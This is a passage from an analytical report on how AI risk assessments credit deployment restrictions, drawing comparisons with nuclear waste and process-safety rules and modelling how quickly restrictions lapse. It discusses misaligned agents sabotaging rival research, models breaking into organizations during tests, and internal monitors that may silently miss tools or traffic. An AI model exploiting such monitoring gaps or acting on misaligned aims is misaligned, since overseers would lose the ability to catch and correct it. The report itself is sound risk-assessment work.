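Anthropic's other reason was stronger protection against use by rival developers. Anthropic raised the grade for limited deployments to moderate from weak, its grade for Opus 4.6. The terms of service still banned such use, and a new classifier detected requests for help developing frontier language models and sent them to Opus 4.8. This gives rivals less reason to rely on Fable 5 for important AI research. But the classifier targets a narrow set of tasks, such as designing chips or building the systems for a model's initial training, and Anthropic expected it not to affect the vast majority of AI research.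 A rival's engineers could still use Fable 5 for much of their other work, where sabotage might also do damage.

Since February, Anthropic had also lowered some of its other grades, including monitoring at other AI developers (from moderate to weak) and the model's lack of inclination to undermine governments (from strong to moderate). The alignment section did not revisit the April argument about agents communicating over the open internet, even though Fable 5 was now available to any paying customer. The argument about internal oversight still applied, so the omission may not have changed the rating. Still, it shows that one restriction can support several parts of an assessment, and that restoring the missing pathways may leave another part out of date.

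### Why the rating rose in August

On 14 August Anthropic published a new report covering all its models. It raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. Two weeks earlier, it had disclosed that its models broke into three organizations during tests.

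The timing also makes wider access an unlikely explanation. The largest increase in outside exposure came on 9 June, when Anthropic restored the two pathways and said that its assessment had not changed. The August report covered events up to 15 July, five weeks later, and nobody outside the company could use Fable 5 for 19 days of those five weeks. Wider access may have contributed to Anthropic's judgment, but Anthropic didn't give it as the reason.

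The inclusion of internal models doesn't explain the change either, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, had already covered models that the company ran only internally. But the models themselves had changed. By July Anthropic was using Model 2, which it considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and had no plans to release. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

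Withholding Model 2 from customers deserves nearly full credit on the two external pathways but none on the six internal ones, where use of the model may be growing.

If incidents in testing led Anthropic to raise its rating, an analyst should raise p, or lower confidence in the measures that contain a model, for both internal and outside use. The percentage credit for a cap on customers need not change, but the cap becomes more valuable. If p doubles, a cap that removes 90% of exposure prevents twice as many expected events, and lifting it adds twice as many.

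### A safeguard that was not running

The August report also disclosed that a safeguard credited in February had been missing from some conversations. Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. About 133 million exchanges, or roughly 12 million a month, went through without them.

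When Anthropic published its February report, the gap was about nine months old and nobody at the company had noticed it. The report listed real-time classifiers among the protections for Anthropic's more capable models. It rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use the company's models to obtain known types of chemical or biological weapon as very low but not negligible. Anthropic has since revised that rating for the worse. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade and says the new rating is no higher than low.

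The classifiers had never run on those conversations, so they deserved no credit there and nothing had eroded. The gap raised total risk proportionally more if the classifiers worked well elsewhere. Suppose a classifier stops 95% of the dangerous requests it checks, so that five in every 100 get through. If it fails to run on 1% of traffic, and dangerous requests are spread evenly, about six get through. If the classifier stops 99%, the same gap roughly doubles the number that get through, from one in 100 to about two.

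Contractors were probably less likely to be seeking a weapon than anonymous members of the public, because a company knows more about its contractors. But a risk report that credits a classifier needs to establish where it runs, and here the error lasted eleven months.

The missing classifiers mattered little for misaligned action, but monitoring for it could fail in the same way. In February, Anthropic's automated supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees, and it did not cover every internal tool. A fault might remove a tool from such a system without any visible sign. Staff could look for such faults by comparing the number of sessions in the product's logs with the number that reached the monitor, and by planting harmless test cases in each tool.

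One disclosed gap is too little evidence to estimate how often safeguards lapse, but it shows that a safeguard does not necessarily cover all traffic merely because the developer has announced it.

### Outside review and the timing of publication

Outside reviewers have focused more on what models can do than on who will use them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the part of the February report on whether AI could automate research. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer rule out dangerous ability. METR pointed out that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

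METR's evidence included impressions of Opus 4.6 from when the model was on general release. Reviewers of a restricted model have less evidence of this kind. When METR tested Mythos 5 before release, it ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and received some additional information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from the developer.

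Neither exercise tested Anthropic's assumptions about deployment. To test them, a reviewer would need to know how much use comes from other AI developers and governments, what tools their agents have, and how often a person checks the work. Anthropic itself has only limited visibility into government use. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had not requested an external review of the August report.

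There was also a dispute over whether Anthropic published its discussion of the risks from Mythos Preview as soon as its policy required. By one account, staff began using an early version on 24 February, and the assessment appeared 42 days later. The delay matters for a risk estimate whatever the policy required, because all six risk pathways in the assessment involved internal use. All six were possible during those six weeks, while the most recent published analysis concentrated on a less capable model. If an assessment is published after the release to customers, it comes too late for the internal use that preceded the release.

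The August report had a similar delay of 30 days between the end of the period it covered and its publication. In that time Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5, and relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards.

### What leads to a new assessment

A risk report can limit the damage from an outdated assumption by naming the events that would make it invalid. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic listed the claims its argument depended on and gave an example of what could undermine each one. Most of the examples concern a new model or a new finding, such as a large improvement in reasoning or a model found attempting an unexpected and seriously misaligned action. Several concern deployment:

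- The company deploys a newly fine-tuned model for broad use, including internal use.
- A model works in a setting where one of the pathways clearly applies but fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it is doing.
- A model does nearly all the important work in a critical safety or security function, and no human expert regularly reviews it closely.
- Anthropic gains credible evidence that a major government where Claude is in use relies on an AI model so heavily that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions.

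The threshold of 25 staff is useful because someone can count them. The trigger for governments is weaker because Anthropic has a limited view of their use, so the condition could be met long before the company learned of it. None of the examples is a general increase in customers or agent-hours.

Anthropic listed fewer triggers for reassessing Mythos Preview. It wrote that it would probably redo the analysis for new training runs that could change its conclusion, but did not list wider access as a trigger. In early June it expanded the programme from about 50 organizations to about 200. Access was still not general, so the stated reason for leaving out the two pathways still applied. General release came a few days later with a new model, which required a new assessment anyway. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic would have reassessed the risk if it had opened Mythos Preview itself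 to the public.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer than Anthropic's triggers to covering growth in use, because its broader rule on changed deployment conditions could apply, although OpenAI decides whether it does. Anthropic's triggers are more specific about the evidence that would undermine its argument. Neither company sets a level of use at which its assessment expires.

A developer could limit its risk assessment by stating the exposure it assumed. The assessment for Mythos Preview, for example, could have been written to apply only while fewer than 100 organizations had access, all of them used the model for defensive work, and none used it in AI research. The expansion in early June would then have required a new analysis, whether or not Anthropic had trained a new model. For internal use, the limit could be a number of agent-hours or a share of actions that no person or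 monitor checks. Such a limit would also cover models that the developer never releases.

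## How nuclear waste and process safety rules credit controls that may lapse

Since the 1980s, US nuclear waste regulators have limited what a safety assessment may assume about future control of a site. Some buried waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, far longer than anyone can promise to guard it. The operator of a disposal site therefore has to show that the site would still be safe enough after people stop looking after it.

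### The 100-year limit

Guards, fences, monitoring and land-use restrictions are called institutional controls because they work only while an institution maintains them. Two federal rules limit how long an assessment may rely on them.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for low-level waste, 10 CFR 61.59, requires a federal or state government to own the land and control access to it. According to FindLaw's *Institutional requirements* (2025), these controls "may not be relied upon for more than 100 years" after the owner takes over the site from its operator.

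The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the other rule, 40 CFR 191.14, for spent fuel, high-level waste and transuranic waste, which contains long-lived elements heavier than uranium. It does not apply to sites that the Commission regulates. EPA's *Assurance requirements* (2006) distinguishes active controls, such as patrols and repairs, from passive ones, such as markers and records. Under the rule, operators should maintain active controls for as long as practicable, but their assessments may not count any benefit from these controls beyond 100 years after disposal.

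EPA thus separated the duty to maintain a control from the credit an assessment can give it. A site's custodian should still repair the fence in year 101, but the assessment has to treat the fence as gone. EPA's guidance on the rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, applies this 100-year limit even though the federal government is committed to keeping ownership of the sites, so EPA was not predicting that control would end then.

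The limit exists because institutions are harder to predict than geology. EPA wrote in its *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1998) that it had found no acceptable method of predicting the future state of society, whereas scientists could make plausible predictions about geology and climate. Neither rule explains why the limit is 100 years instead of 50 or 200. Even an arbitrary limit has some value, because it stops an applicant from assuming whatever duration would make its site pass.

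The 100-year limit for low-level waste may change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Update to Radioactive Waste Disposal Rules* (2026) announced a revision that would rely more on analysis of each site, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 15 December 2026 as the planned date for the final rule.

### Drilling at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), near Carlsbad, New Mexico, shows how such a limit works in a calculation. The Department of Energy (DOE) buries transuranic waste from nuclear weapons production there, in a salt bed 2,150 feet underground. Before DOE could open the site, EPA had to certify that releases of radioactive material would stay within legal limits for 10,000 years.

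EPA's *Overview of major performance assessment issues* (1998) explains that DOE expected essentially no releases unless somebody drilled into the waste. Companies looking for oil and gas, which the surrounding region produces, had drilled almost all of its deep boreholes over the previous century. The number of boreholes through the waste therefore plays the same part here as exposure does in a risk estimate for an AI model.

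EPA's rules required DOE to assume that drilling would continue at its average rate over the previous 100 years, 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years. The waste covers 0.126 square kilometres, so without controls about 5.9 boreholes would pass through it in 10,000 years. DOE assumed that active controls would prevent all drilling for the first century, and that markers and records would cut drilling by 99% for another 600 years.

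| Years after closure | Controls assumed | Expected boreholes with credit for markers | Expected boreholes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Fence and patrols | 0 | 0 |
| 100–700 | Markers and records | 0.004 | 0.354 |
| 700–10,000 | None | 5.484 | 5.484 |
| Total | | 5.49 | 5.84 |

The 99% credit for markers lowers the expected number of boreholes over the full period by only 6%, and the probability of at least one borehole from 99.7% to 99.6%. An assessment that stopped at year 700 would show a much larger effect, because the same credit cuts that probability from about 30% to 0.4% over those years.

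### What EPA accepted and what it refused

EPA accepted DOE's assumption that active controls would work perfectly for 100 years. EPA's *Active institutional controls* required DOE to support any assumption about the controls' effect by describing them in detail. DOE planned a fence, a road around the site, warning signs and regular patrols. Members of the public objected that the assumption was unreasonable. EPA conceded that nobody could be certain the controls would work perfectly, but found that DOE was already able to carry them out. It added that an oil company needs permits, substantial resources and a lot of time to set up a well, so a patrol should notice one.

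Treating a very good control as perfect did little harm here, because even with no fence or patrols, the first century would have added only 0.06 expected boreholes. The same assumption is riskier if much of the total exposure falls within the controlled period.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to give the Department of Energy (DOE) credit for markers and records, although its rules allowed DOE to request it. A federal court had upheld that approach. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *New Mexico v. EPA*, the court found it sensible to make DOE justify any credit because it is hard to predict whether markers will work. The rule, reproduced in DOE's *Compliance Recertification Application 2014* (2014), limits such credit to several hundred years, lets it decrease over time, and never allows DOE to assume that markers will eliminate drilling.

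DOE's request for 99% stayed within those limits, but EPA found the evidence inadequate. DOE had not used a formal expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and recording specialists' estimates and their uncertainty. This was feasible, since DOE had run a five-day elicitation in May 1997 to estimate the size of waste particles. EPA also thought a credit of nearly 100% understated the uncertainty in a region where companies were actively looking for oil and gas. EPA left DOE free to make a better-supported request later, subject to public comment, but DOE claimed no credit for markers in its 2004 recertification application.

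WIPP didn't need the marker credit to pass. Before the ruling, EPA had told DOE to repeat its calculations with 24 changed inputs, and DOE left out the credit in that run. Average releases rose by up to three times but remained about ten times below the legal limit. Repeating an assessment with a doubtful credit set to zero takes little work, and if the risk is still acceptable, assessors don't need to settle how long the control will last.

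The later history of the markers supports EPA's caution. DOE originally planned to build a test version of the earth bank and markers between 2004 and 2009. By the end of 2007 the date had moved to 2018, and in 2010 DOE asked for a further extension. The delay has harmed nobody, because the site doesn't need permanent markers until it closes. But if EPA had granted the credit in 1998, the assessment would have depended for years on a design DOE had not tested.

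EPA also limited its approval to the controls it had inspected. DOE had demonstrated the required checks on the contents of waste containers only at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and only for one category of older waste. EPA allowed shipments of that waste and required separate approval for everything else.

### Reassessment after a change

The certification covers 10,000 years, but EPA continues to review it. DOE must report planned and unplanned changes that differ significantly from its latest application. EPA can then modify or revoke the certification, or suspend it quickly if public health is threatened. Congress also requires EPA to decide every five years whether the site still complies, as EPA (2022) noted when it renewed the certification.

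For example, DOE wanted to add two underground waste areas, called panels. Radwaste Solutions' *EPA approves expanded waste storage at WIPP* (2025) reports that EPA approved them after reviewing DOE's information, independent analyses and public comments. In its letter to DOE, EPA (2025) said it had made its own adjustments to the calculations and that releases still stayed below the limit.

DOE also updates the exposure in its assessment. The Department of Energy's *Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2010) gives the drilling rate for each application as 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years in the first, 52.5 in 2004 and 58.5 in 2009. A credit calculated for the first application would therefore have applied to 25% more drilling by 2009, even though the site's own controls had not changed.

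### Planning for controls to fail

WIPP is a purpose-built repository, but DOE is also responsible for many contaminated factories and laboratories. DOE commissioned the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to study how to manage them. Grist reports that more than two-thirds of the 144 sites would never be clean enough for unrestricted public use. DOE would therefore have to rely on controls over people's behaviour at most of them.

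The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) concluded that DOE needed to plan the long-term management of these sites much more systematically. According to EHS Today, the report found no convincing evidence that surveillance, fences and restrictions in property deeds would be reliable over the long run. DOE had not secured adequate funding or specified the details of its plans. The committee's chair, Thomas Leschine, attributed many of the weaknesses to the fallibility of institutions. The National Research Council expected improving institutions to be as difficult as improving the technology, and argued that DOE could not count on follow-through without understanding why institutions succeed and fail.

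Its advice, as Grist summarises it, was to assume that most of DOE's efforts to contain the waste "will eventually fail". This is in one respect more demanding than the 100-year limit, which on its own lets a planner treat a fence as perfect for a century. A planner who expects failure has to ask at the outset what would happen if the fence failed early, who would notice and who would pay for repairs.

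But "eventually" does not specify a lapse rate. A control that is certain to fail within 1,000 years may still deserve nearly full credit for the next ten. The advice is a good reason to prepare for failure, but it does little to justify giving every control zero credit.

### Audits and change management in process safety

Chemical plants work on shorter timescales than waste repositories, and their safeguards can stop working within a day. Many companies estimate the risk with layer of protection analysis, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set out in a 2001 book. The analyst multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. If a cooling system fails once in ten years, the automatic shutdown fails one time in ten, and the relief valve fails one time in 100, the expected frequency of an accident is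 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or once in 10,000 years.

The method counts a safeguard only if it can prevent the accident by itself, is independent of the original fault and of the other safeguards in the calculation, and is auditable, meaning that tests and records can confirm it works. A relief valve that nobody tests gets no credit, even though it may well open when needed. The independence condition would exclude an AI reviewer that shares the agent's weights, at least until the developer had shown that the two do not fail together.

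IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, requires regular tests because many failures are invisible until an emergency. If such a safeguard breaks down at a rate of λ per year, and staff test and repair it every T years, it is out of action for an average fraction of about

λT/2

of the time, as long as λT is small. With a breakdown rate of 2% a year, annual tests keep the average at 1%. If the company tests only once every ten years, it rises to almost 10%, although the equipment is the same. Testing thus limits the damage from a lapse that nobody has noticed, such as the eleven months in which Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations.

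The standard also requires a company to analyse the safety effects of a change, and to authorize it, before making it. An accident at WIPP shows why even small changes need this review. In February 2014, a drum from Los Alamos burst underground and released radioactive material. Investigators found that workers packing the waste had used a wheat-based cat litter instead of a mineral absorbent, and that the litter had reacted with nitrate salts in the drum. DOE stopped burying waste at WIPP for almost three years. Los Alamos had passed EPA's inspection in 1998, years before the packing method was adopted, so the inspection could not show that the method was safe.

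Audits and change procedures are also institutional controls that staff can neglect. On the night of the 1984 Bhopal disaster, the plant's refrigeration system was shut down and its flare tower was out of service. A risk estimate based on the plant's design would have credited both. An audit helps only if it examines the equipment as it is running and if somebody has the authority to stop the plant when a safeguard is missing.

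### Three rules for crediting a restriction

Nuclear and process-safety practice suggests three rules that an analyst could apply to a deployment restriction:

- **Limit the credited duration.** The assessment names a date after which the restriction counts for nothing, even if the developer intends to keep it longer.
- **Credit only what somebody has verified.** The developer has to show that the restriction is working, how much it reduces exposure and which products and users it covers.
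- **Withdraw the credit when conditions change.** If the restriction, the model or the amount of use changes materially, the old credit ends until somebody has redone the assessment.

Anthropic came close to following the last of these rules in June 2026, when it restored two risk pathways to its assessment on the day of general release. Unlike this practice, the duration limit would have covered a restriction that weakens without a new model or an announcement.

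Limiting how long a control earns credit could discourage developers from maintaining it. If a customer cap earns no credit after six months, the developer has less reason to keep it for a seventh. EPA reduces this problem by telling operators to maintain active controls for as long as practicable, whether or not they earn credit. AI developers have no equivalent duty to maintain a customer cap.

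### Where the comparison fails

The 100-year figure has no counterpart for AI. The limited releases of 2026 lasted from a few days to about two months. Scaling the figure down proportionally doesn't work either, because a century is 1% of WIPP's 10,000-year regulatory period, and 1% of a year is less than four days. Analysts have to base a duration limit for an AI restriction on evidence of how long similar restrictions have lasted. This evidence is easier to collect for AI restrictions, which end often enough to study, than for waste repositories, which no one has observed for 10,000 years.

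DOE's incentives also differ from an AI developer's. DOE would gain nothing from the accidental drilling in its assessment, but a developer gains revenue by lifting a cap, and gains most when demand is highest. Restrictions are therefore especially likely to lapse when removing them would add the most exposure. DOE did have something to gain from claiming a generous credit for its markers, since that made its site look safer, but a separate agency could refuse the claim. AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much credit their restrictions deserve.

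The largest difference is how fast use grows. At WIPP, it was tolerable to assume that drilling would continue at its average rate over the past century, because the estimated rate rose by only 25% in 13 years. Token use through Google's API recently grew 4.6-fold in one year, so a forecast that repeated the previous year's total would have been too low by that factor. A review every five years would also come far too late. If use grew by a factor of 1.5 to 4.6 each year, it would rise eightfold to about 2,000-fold between reviews, although growth at the upper rate could hardly continue that long.

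Growth also changes when protection is worth most. Radioactive waste becomes less dangerous as it decays, so a fence that lasts only the first century covers its most radioactive period. But when an AI model's use is growing, a restriction that lasts only the first few months covers the period with the least exposure.

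## Calculating the credit for a restriction that may not last

To credit a restriction over a year or more, an analyst needs to estimate how long it will stay in force. The release histories provide a small set of durations to start from. The analyst can combine these with a forecast of growth in use to calculate the average reduction in exposure over the period that matters for the decision.

### How long restrictions have lasted

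The table covers limits on who could use a model, what customers could build with it and how long a session could run. It leaves out content filters and bans on fine-tuning because they hardly change the number of sessions in which a misaligned agent could act. It also leaves out limits with no clear start date, such as Anthropic's two bans on military uses.

| Restriction | Start | End | Days | What counted as the end |
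|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, selected organizations | 3 Sept 2026 | Sept 2026 | A few | Access for subscribers and API customers |
| LLaMA weights, approved researchers | 24 Feb 2023 | 3 Mar 2023 | 7 | Leak |
| Stable Diffusion weights withheld | Aug 2022 | Aug 2022 | 12 | Leak |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, approved customers | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 | General release |
| Fable 5 suspended | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 19 | Return after the government lifted its controls |
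| Bing Chat session limit | 17 Feb 2023 | 25 Mar 2023 | 36 | Limit reached 20 turns |
| Mythos-class models, selected organizations | 7 Apr 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 63 | General release of a successor |
| Bing Chat waitlist | Feb 2023 | May 2023 | About 90 | Waitlist dropped |
| GPT-4 API waitlist | 14 Mar 2023 | 6 July 2023 | 114 | Access for existing paying customers |
| Claude for Chrome, Max subscribers | 26 Aug 2025 | 18 Dec 2025 | 114 | Access for all paying subscribers |
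| Operator, Pro subscribers | 23 Jan 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 175 | Successor offered on the $20 plan |
| DALL·E 2 waitlist | Apr 2022 | 28 Sept 2022 | About 175 | Waitlist dropped |
| GPT-2 full model withheld | 14 Feb 2019 | 5 Nov 2019 | 264 | Weights published |
| GPT-3 API waitlist | 11 June 2020 | 18 Nov 2021 | 525 | Waitlist dropped |
| GPT-3 application review | June 2020 | 1 Mar 2023 | About 993 | Review abolished |
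| Anthropic's Model 2, internal use only | By 15 July 2026 | None known | 30+ | Censored on 14 August |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | 28 Sept 2026 | None known | 63+ | Censored on 30 November |
| Mythos models without the public cyber blocks | 7 Apr 2026 | None known | 237+ | Censored on 30 November |

The last three restrictions were still in force when public information about them ran out. Statisticians call such durations censored, meaning that the true duration is at least as long as the recorded one. Dropping censored cases discards evidence that some restrictions last. Treating them as if they had ended on the last recorded day is also wrong, because the recorded duration is only a minimum.

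### A survival curve

A survival curve gives the share of restrictions still in force after any number of days. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate one, includes each censored case for as long as it was observed. Whenever a restriction ends, the analyst takes the restrictions that were under observation just before, calculates the fraction that continued, and multiplies the running share by that fraction.

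Five of the 18 restrictions ended within 19 days (counting GPT-6 Astra's few days as four), so the share still in force falls to 13/18, or 72%. Model 2 leaves the calculation at 30 days without lowering the share. When the Bing Chat limit ended at 36 days, 11 of the 12 restrictions still under observation continued, so the share falls to 72% × 11/12, or 66%.

| Days since the start | Under observation just before | Ended | Share still in force afterwards |
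|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 19 | 18 at the start | 5 | 72% |
| 36 | 12 | 1 | 66% |
| 63 | 11 | 1 | 60% |
| 90 | 9 | 1 | 53% |
| 114 | 8 | 2 | 40% |
| 175 | 6 | 2 | 27% |
| 264 | 3 | 1 | 18% |
| 525 | 2 | 1 | 9% |
| 993 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The share of restrictions still in force falls below half at 114 days, so that is the estimated median life. About 18% last longer than a year. Without the three censored cases, the median would have been 90 days.

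The method works only if censoring is unrelated to how close a restriction is to ending. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, states the same condition for a similar calculation about agents, where the observer must stop at a point fixed in advance. The 30 November cut-off nearly meets this condition because it applies to every case. Model 2's cut-off is more doubtful because it is the date of Anthropic's last public report on the model, and a company might stop discussing a restriction because it is preparing to end it.

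### Why the curve gives only a range

Even if these 18 cases were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the median would run from 19 to 175 days. But the sample underrepresents quietly maintained restrictions, so the true median may be longer than the table suggests. It also underrepresents restrictions that nobody enforces, which would make the true median shorter.

The durations also depend on what counts as the end of a restriction. Bing Chat's session limit lasted four days if it ended with Microsoft's first increase, 36 if it ended when the limit exceeded the session length at which trouble began, and more than 104 if it continued for as long as any limit remained. In the table, limited access to Mythos-class models ends with Fable 5, although Anthropic never made Mythos Preview itself generally available. By the same reasoning, the restriction on GPT-6.1 Astra ended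 after 50 days, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

The cases are also not independent. Nine of the 18 come from OpenAI, and three concern the same family of Anthropic models. Two GPT-3 restrictions account for the entire curve beyond 264 days.

The median therefore varies widely with reasonable choices about which cases to include. With only the seven restrictions from 2026, it is 63 days. Without the two leaks and the two cases that depended on the US government, it is 175 days. An analyst could defend any figure from about two to six months as the typical life of a publicized restriction. A strict cap that a developer adopts quietly and has no commercial reason to lift might last much longer, but these cases provide almost no evidence about such caps.

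To get a better sample, someone would have to choose a set of models before knowing what happened to them, record every restriction at launch, and check each one on fixed dates. Developers could supply most of this information from their own records.

Of the 18 restrictions, 15 ended and three did not. Together they were in force for about eight years, which gives an average rate of 15/8, or 1.9 lapses per restriction-year. Lapses were more frequent at the start, with five in the first 20 days, when a constant rate would predict fewer than two. Several of the restrictions that ended early were short by design, such as the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so an analyst who knows a developer's plan should use that plan instead of the average rate.

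### From a lapse rate to a credit

Let r be the fraction of exposure that remains while a restriction is in force. For a cap that removes 90% of use, r is 0.1. Suppose use would grow at a continuous rate g without the restriction, so that after t years it would be e^(gt) times its starting level. If the restriction lapses at a constant rate h, the probability that it is still in force at time t is e^(−ht).

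At that moment the restriction removes a fraction 1 − r of use with probability e^(−ht), and otherwise removes nothing. The expected amount it removes is therefore (1 − r) × e^(−ht) × e^(gt). Adding this up over a period of T years and dividing by all the use that would have occurred without the restriction gives the credit:

C = (1 − r) × ∫₀ᵀ e^((g−h)t) dt / ∫₀ᵀ e^(gt) dt

With flat use, where g is zero, this becomes

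C = (1 − r) × (1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT).

The per-use rate does not appear in either formula because it multiplies exposure both with and without the restriction, so it cancels as long as it is constant and independent of the lapse. An analyst can therefore calculate the percentage by which a restriction reduces risk without knowing how dangerous the model is.

The examples use a cap with r = 0.1 and a median life of one year, which corresponds to a lapse rate of 0.69 per year. This median is about three times the one in the table, to allow for the long-lived restrictions that the table misses. The last column repeats the calculation with the table's rate.

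| Period assessed and growth in use | Credit if the median life is one year | Credit at 1.9 lapses a year |
|---|---|---|
| First three months, flat use | 83% | 72% |
| One year, flat use | 65% | 40% |
| One year, use triples | 61% | 34% |
| Three years, flat use | 38% | 16% |
| Three years, use triples yearly | 22% | 4% |
| Third year only, use triples yearly | 15% | Under 1% |

A nominal 90% reduction thus shrinks to 38% over three years even if use never grows. The restriction has a one in eight chance of lasting that long. Growth in use lowers the credit further because most of the use then falls in the later months, when the restriction is probably gone. Measurements suggest that use grows by a factor of 1.5 to 4.6 a year, a range that includes the tripling in the example. The three-year credit is 31% at the low end of that range and 19% at the high end.

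The bottom row applies to a pathway that can't cause harm yet. For example, a misaligned agent might be able to disrupt a power grid only after grid operators have connected such agents to their control systems. If that takes two years, the restriction prevents no harm on this pathway during that time, so its credit here depends only on its chance of surviving into the third year.

The formula assumes that use jumps to its unrestricted level as soon as the restriction lapses. If customers take months to arrive, the true credit is somewhat higher. If the wait has built up demand that would not otherwise have existed, the true credit is lower.

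### Short reports and long decisions

The 83% credit for three months and the 22% credit for three years are both correct. A developer that publishes a risk report every quarter could therefore correctly claim a credit of over 80% in each report, as long as the restriction was still in force on the day of publication.

Suppose use triples each year and an unrestricted model would cause 0.001 expected harmful events in its first three months. With the cap, the figure in the first report would be about 0.0002. Over three years, the expected number is 0.064, about 360 times as high. Most of the difference comes from later growth in use and the likely end of the cap, both of which fall outside the first report's three months.

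Risk also rises if the cap never lapses. If use triples every year, then after 25 months a model whose cap removes 90% of use has about as many sessions as an uncapped model had at the start. Each report could still correctly give the cap a 90% credit, because the credit is a percentage of a growing total.

The calculation should therefore cover the period over which the decision's consequences are likely to last. Three months is enough for deciding whether to continue a trial that the developer can stop next week. The estimate should cover years if the decision is to publish a model's weights, which is permanent, or to build up a large group of customers who depend on the model, which is hard to undo.

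### When the lapse rate is uncertain

With so few cases, an analyst may find two very different lapse rates plausible. Suppose the restriction's median life is equally likely to be three months or three years. Over three years of flat use, the credit is 11% in the first case and 65% in the second, so the expected credit is 38%. Averaging the two lapse rates before applying the formula would give only 20%. The analyst has to average the credits instead, because a high lapse rate can't reduce the credit below zero, while a low one can preserve most of it.

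The longer a restriction survives, the more likely it is to be a durable one, which is a good reason to revise credits upward as well as downward. A restriction with a median life of three months has about a 6% chance of lasting a year, compared with about 79% for one with a median life of three years. If a restriction is still in force after a year, the probability that it is the kind with the three-year median rises from 50% to 93%, and its credit for the next three years rises from 38% to 61%. However, a year of survival is weak evidence that a restriction will last if its circumstances have just changed, for example because a competitor has released a similar model without it.

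### Why the cause of a lapse matters

The formula fails if dangerous models are more or less likely than safe ones to lose their restrictions. For example, a developer is equally likely to have built either of two models. One causes 1 harmful event per billion sessions and the other causes 9. With a billion sessions each and no restrictions, the two would cause 10 events in total. A cap cuts use of both by 90%, but the developer lifts it on one of them for the whole period.

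If good evidence leads the developer to lift the cap on the safer model, the total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 events, a reduction of 81%. If the developer lifts the cap on the more dangerous model, the total is 9 + 0.1 = 9.1 events, a reduction of 9%. Choosing at random gives an average of 5.5 events, a reduction of 45%. The cap lapses for half of the exposure in all three cases, so an analyst who looked only at durations could not distinguish them.

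The expected number of events is the average per-use rate times the average exposure, plus the covariance of the two. The covariance is negative if exposure tends to be high when the rate is low, which happens when developers lift restrictions because sound tests indicate that the rate is low.

Tests sometimes misjudge which model is safer. If a test picks out the safer model with probability q, the reduction is 9% + 72% × q. A test that is right three times out of four gives 63%, still well above the 45% for a random choice. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol looks like the favourable kind of choice, if its tests ranked the two models correctly.

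Some restrictions lapse for reasons that have little to do with danger. A waitlist that ends when new chips arrive is close to the random case, and so is a leak. Commercial pressure could produce the worst case, because a more capable model usually has more customers waiting and can do more damage if misaligned. The restriction that costs the developer the most may therefore also prevent the most harm.

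The same arithmetic applies to demand. Suppose the figures 1 and 9 are how much use two equally dangerous models would attract. If the developer lifts the restriction only on the more popular model, the reduction in harm is again 9%.

Ideally, an analyst would estimate a separate lapse rate for each cause. Bouke's method allows for several competing endings, and applying it to the 18 restrictions gives an 11% chance of a leak within the first two weeks. An analyst can't get the equivalent figures for evidence and commercial pressure from the table, because in most of the other endings the company had both motives.

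### Expected events and the chance of at least one

The credit applies to the expected number of harmful events. Many decisions depend instead on the probability of at least one, and converting the expected number directly into a probability slightly overstates the risk. Suppose an unrestricted model would cause one expected event over three years of flat use. The example cap lowers the expected number to 0.62, and putting 0.62 into the formula 1 − e^(−N) gives a probability of 46%. Calculating the probability for each possible lapse date and then averaging the results gives the correct figure, 44%.

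The two methods differ because a very early lapse adds events to a history that probably already contains one, which doesn't raise the probability much. The difference disappears when the risk is small. If the unrestricted model would cause 0.1 expected events, both methods give 6.0%. Uncertainty about the per-use rate matters far more than this correction.

### Five policies for giving credit

An analyst, developer or regulator could turn these calculations into a rule in several ways. The table applies five policies to the cap with a median life of one year. In this illustration, a contract prevents the developer from lifting the cap in the first six months.

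| Policy | Three-year credit, flat use | Three-year credit, use triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 90% | 90% |
| No credit | 0% | 0% |
| Credit for the binding period only | 15% | 3% |
| Expected credit | 38% | 22% |
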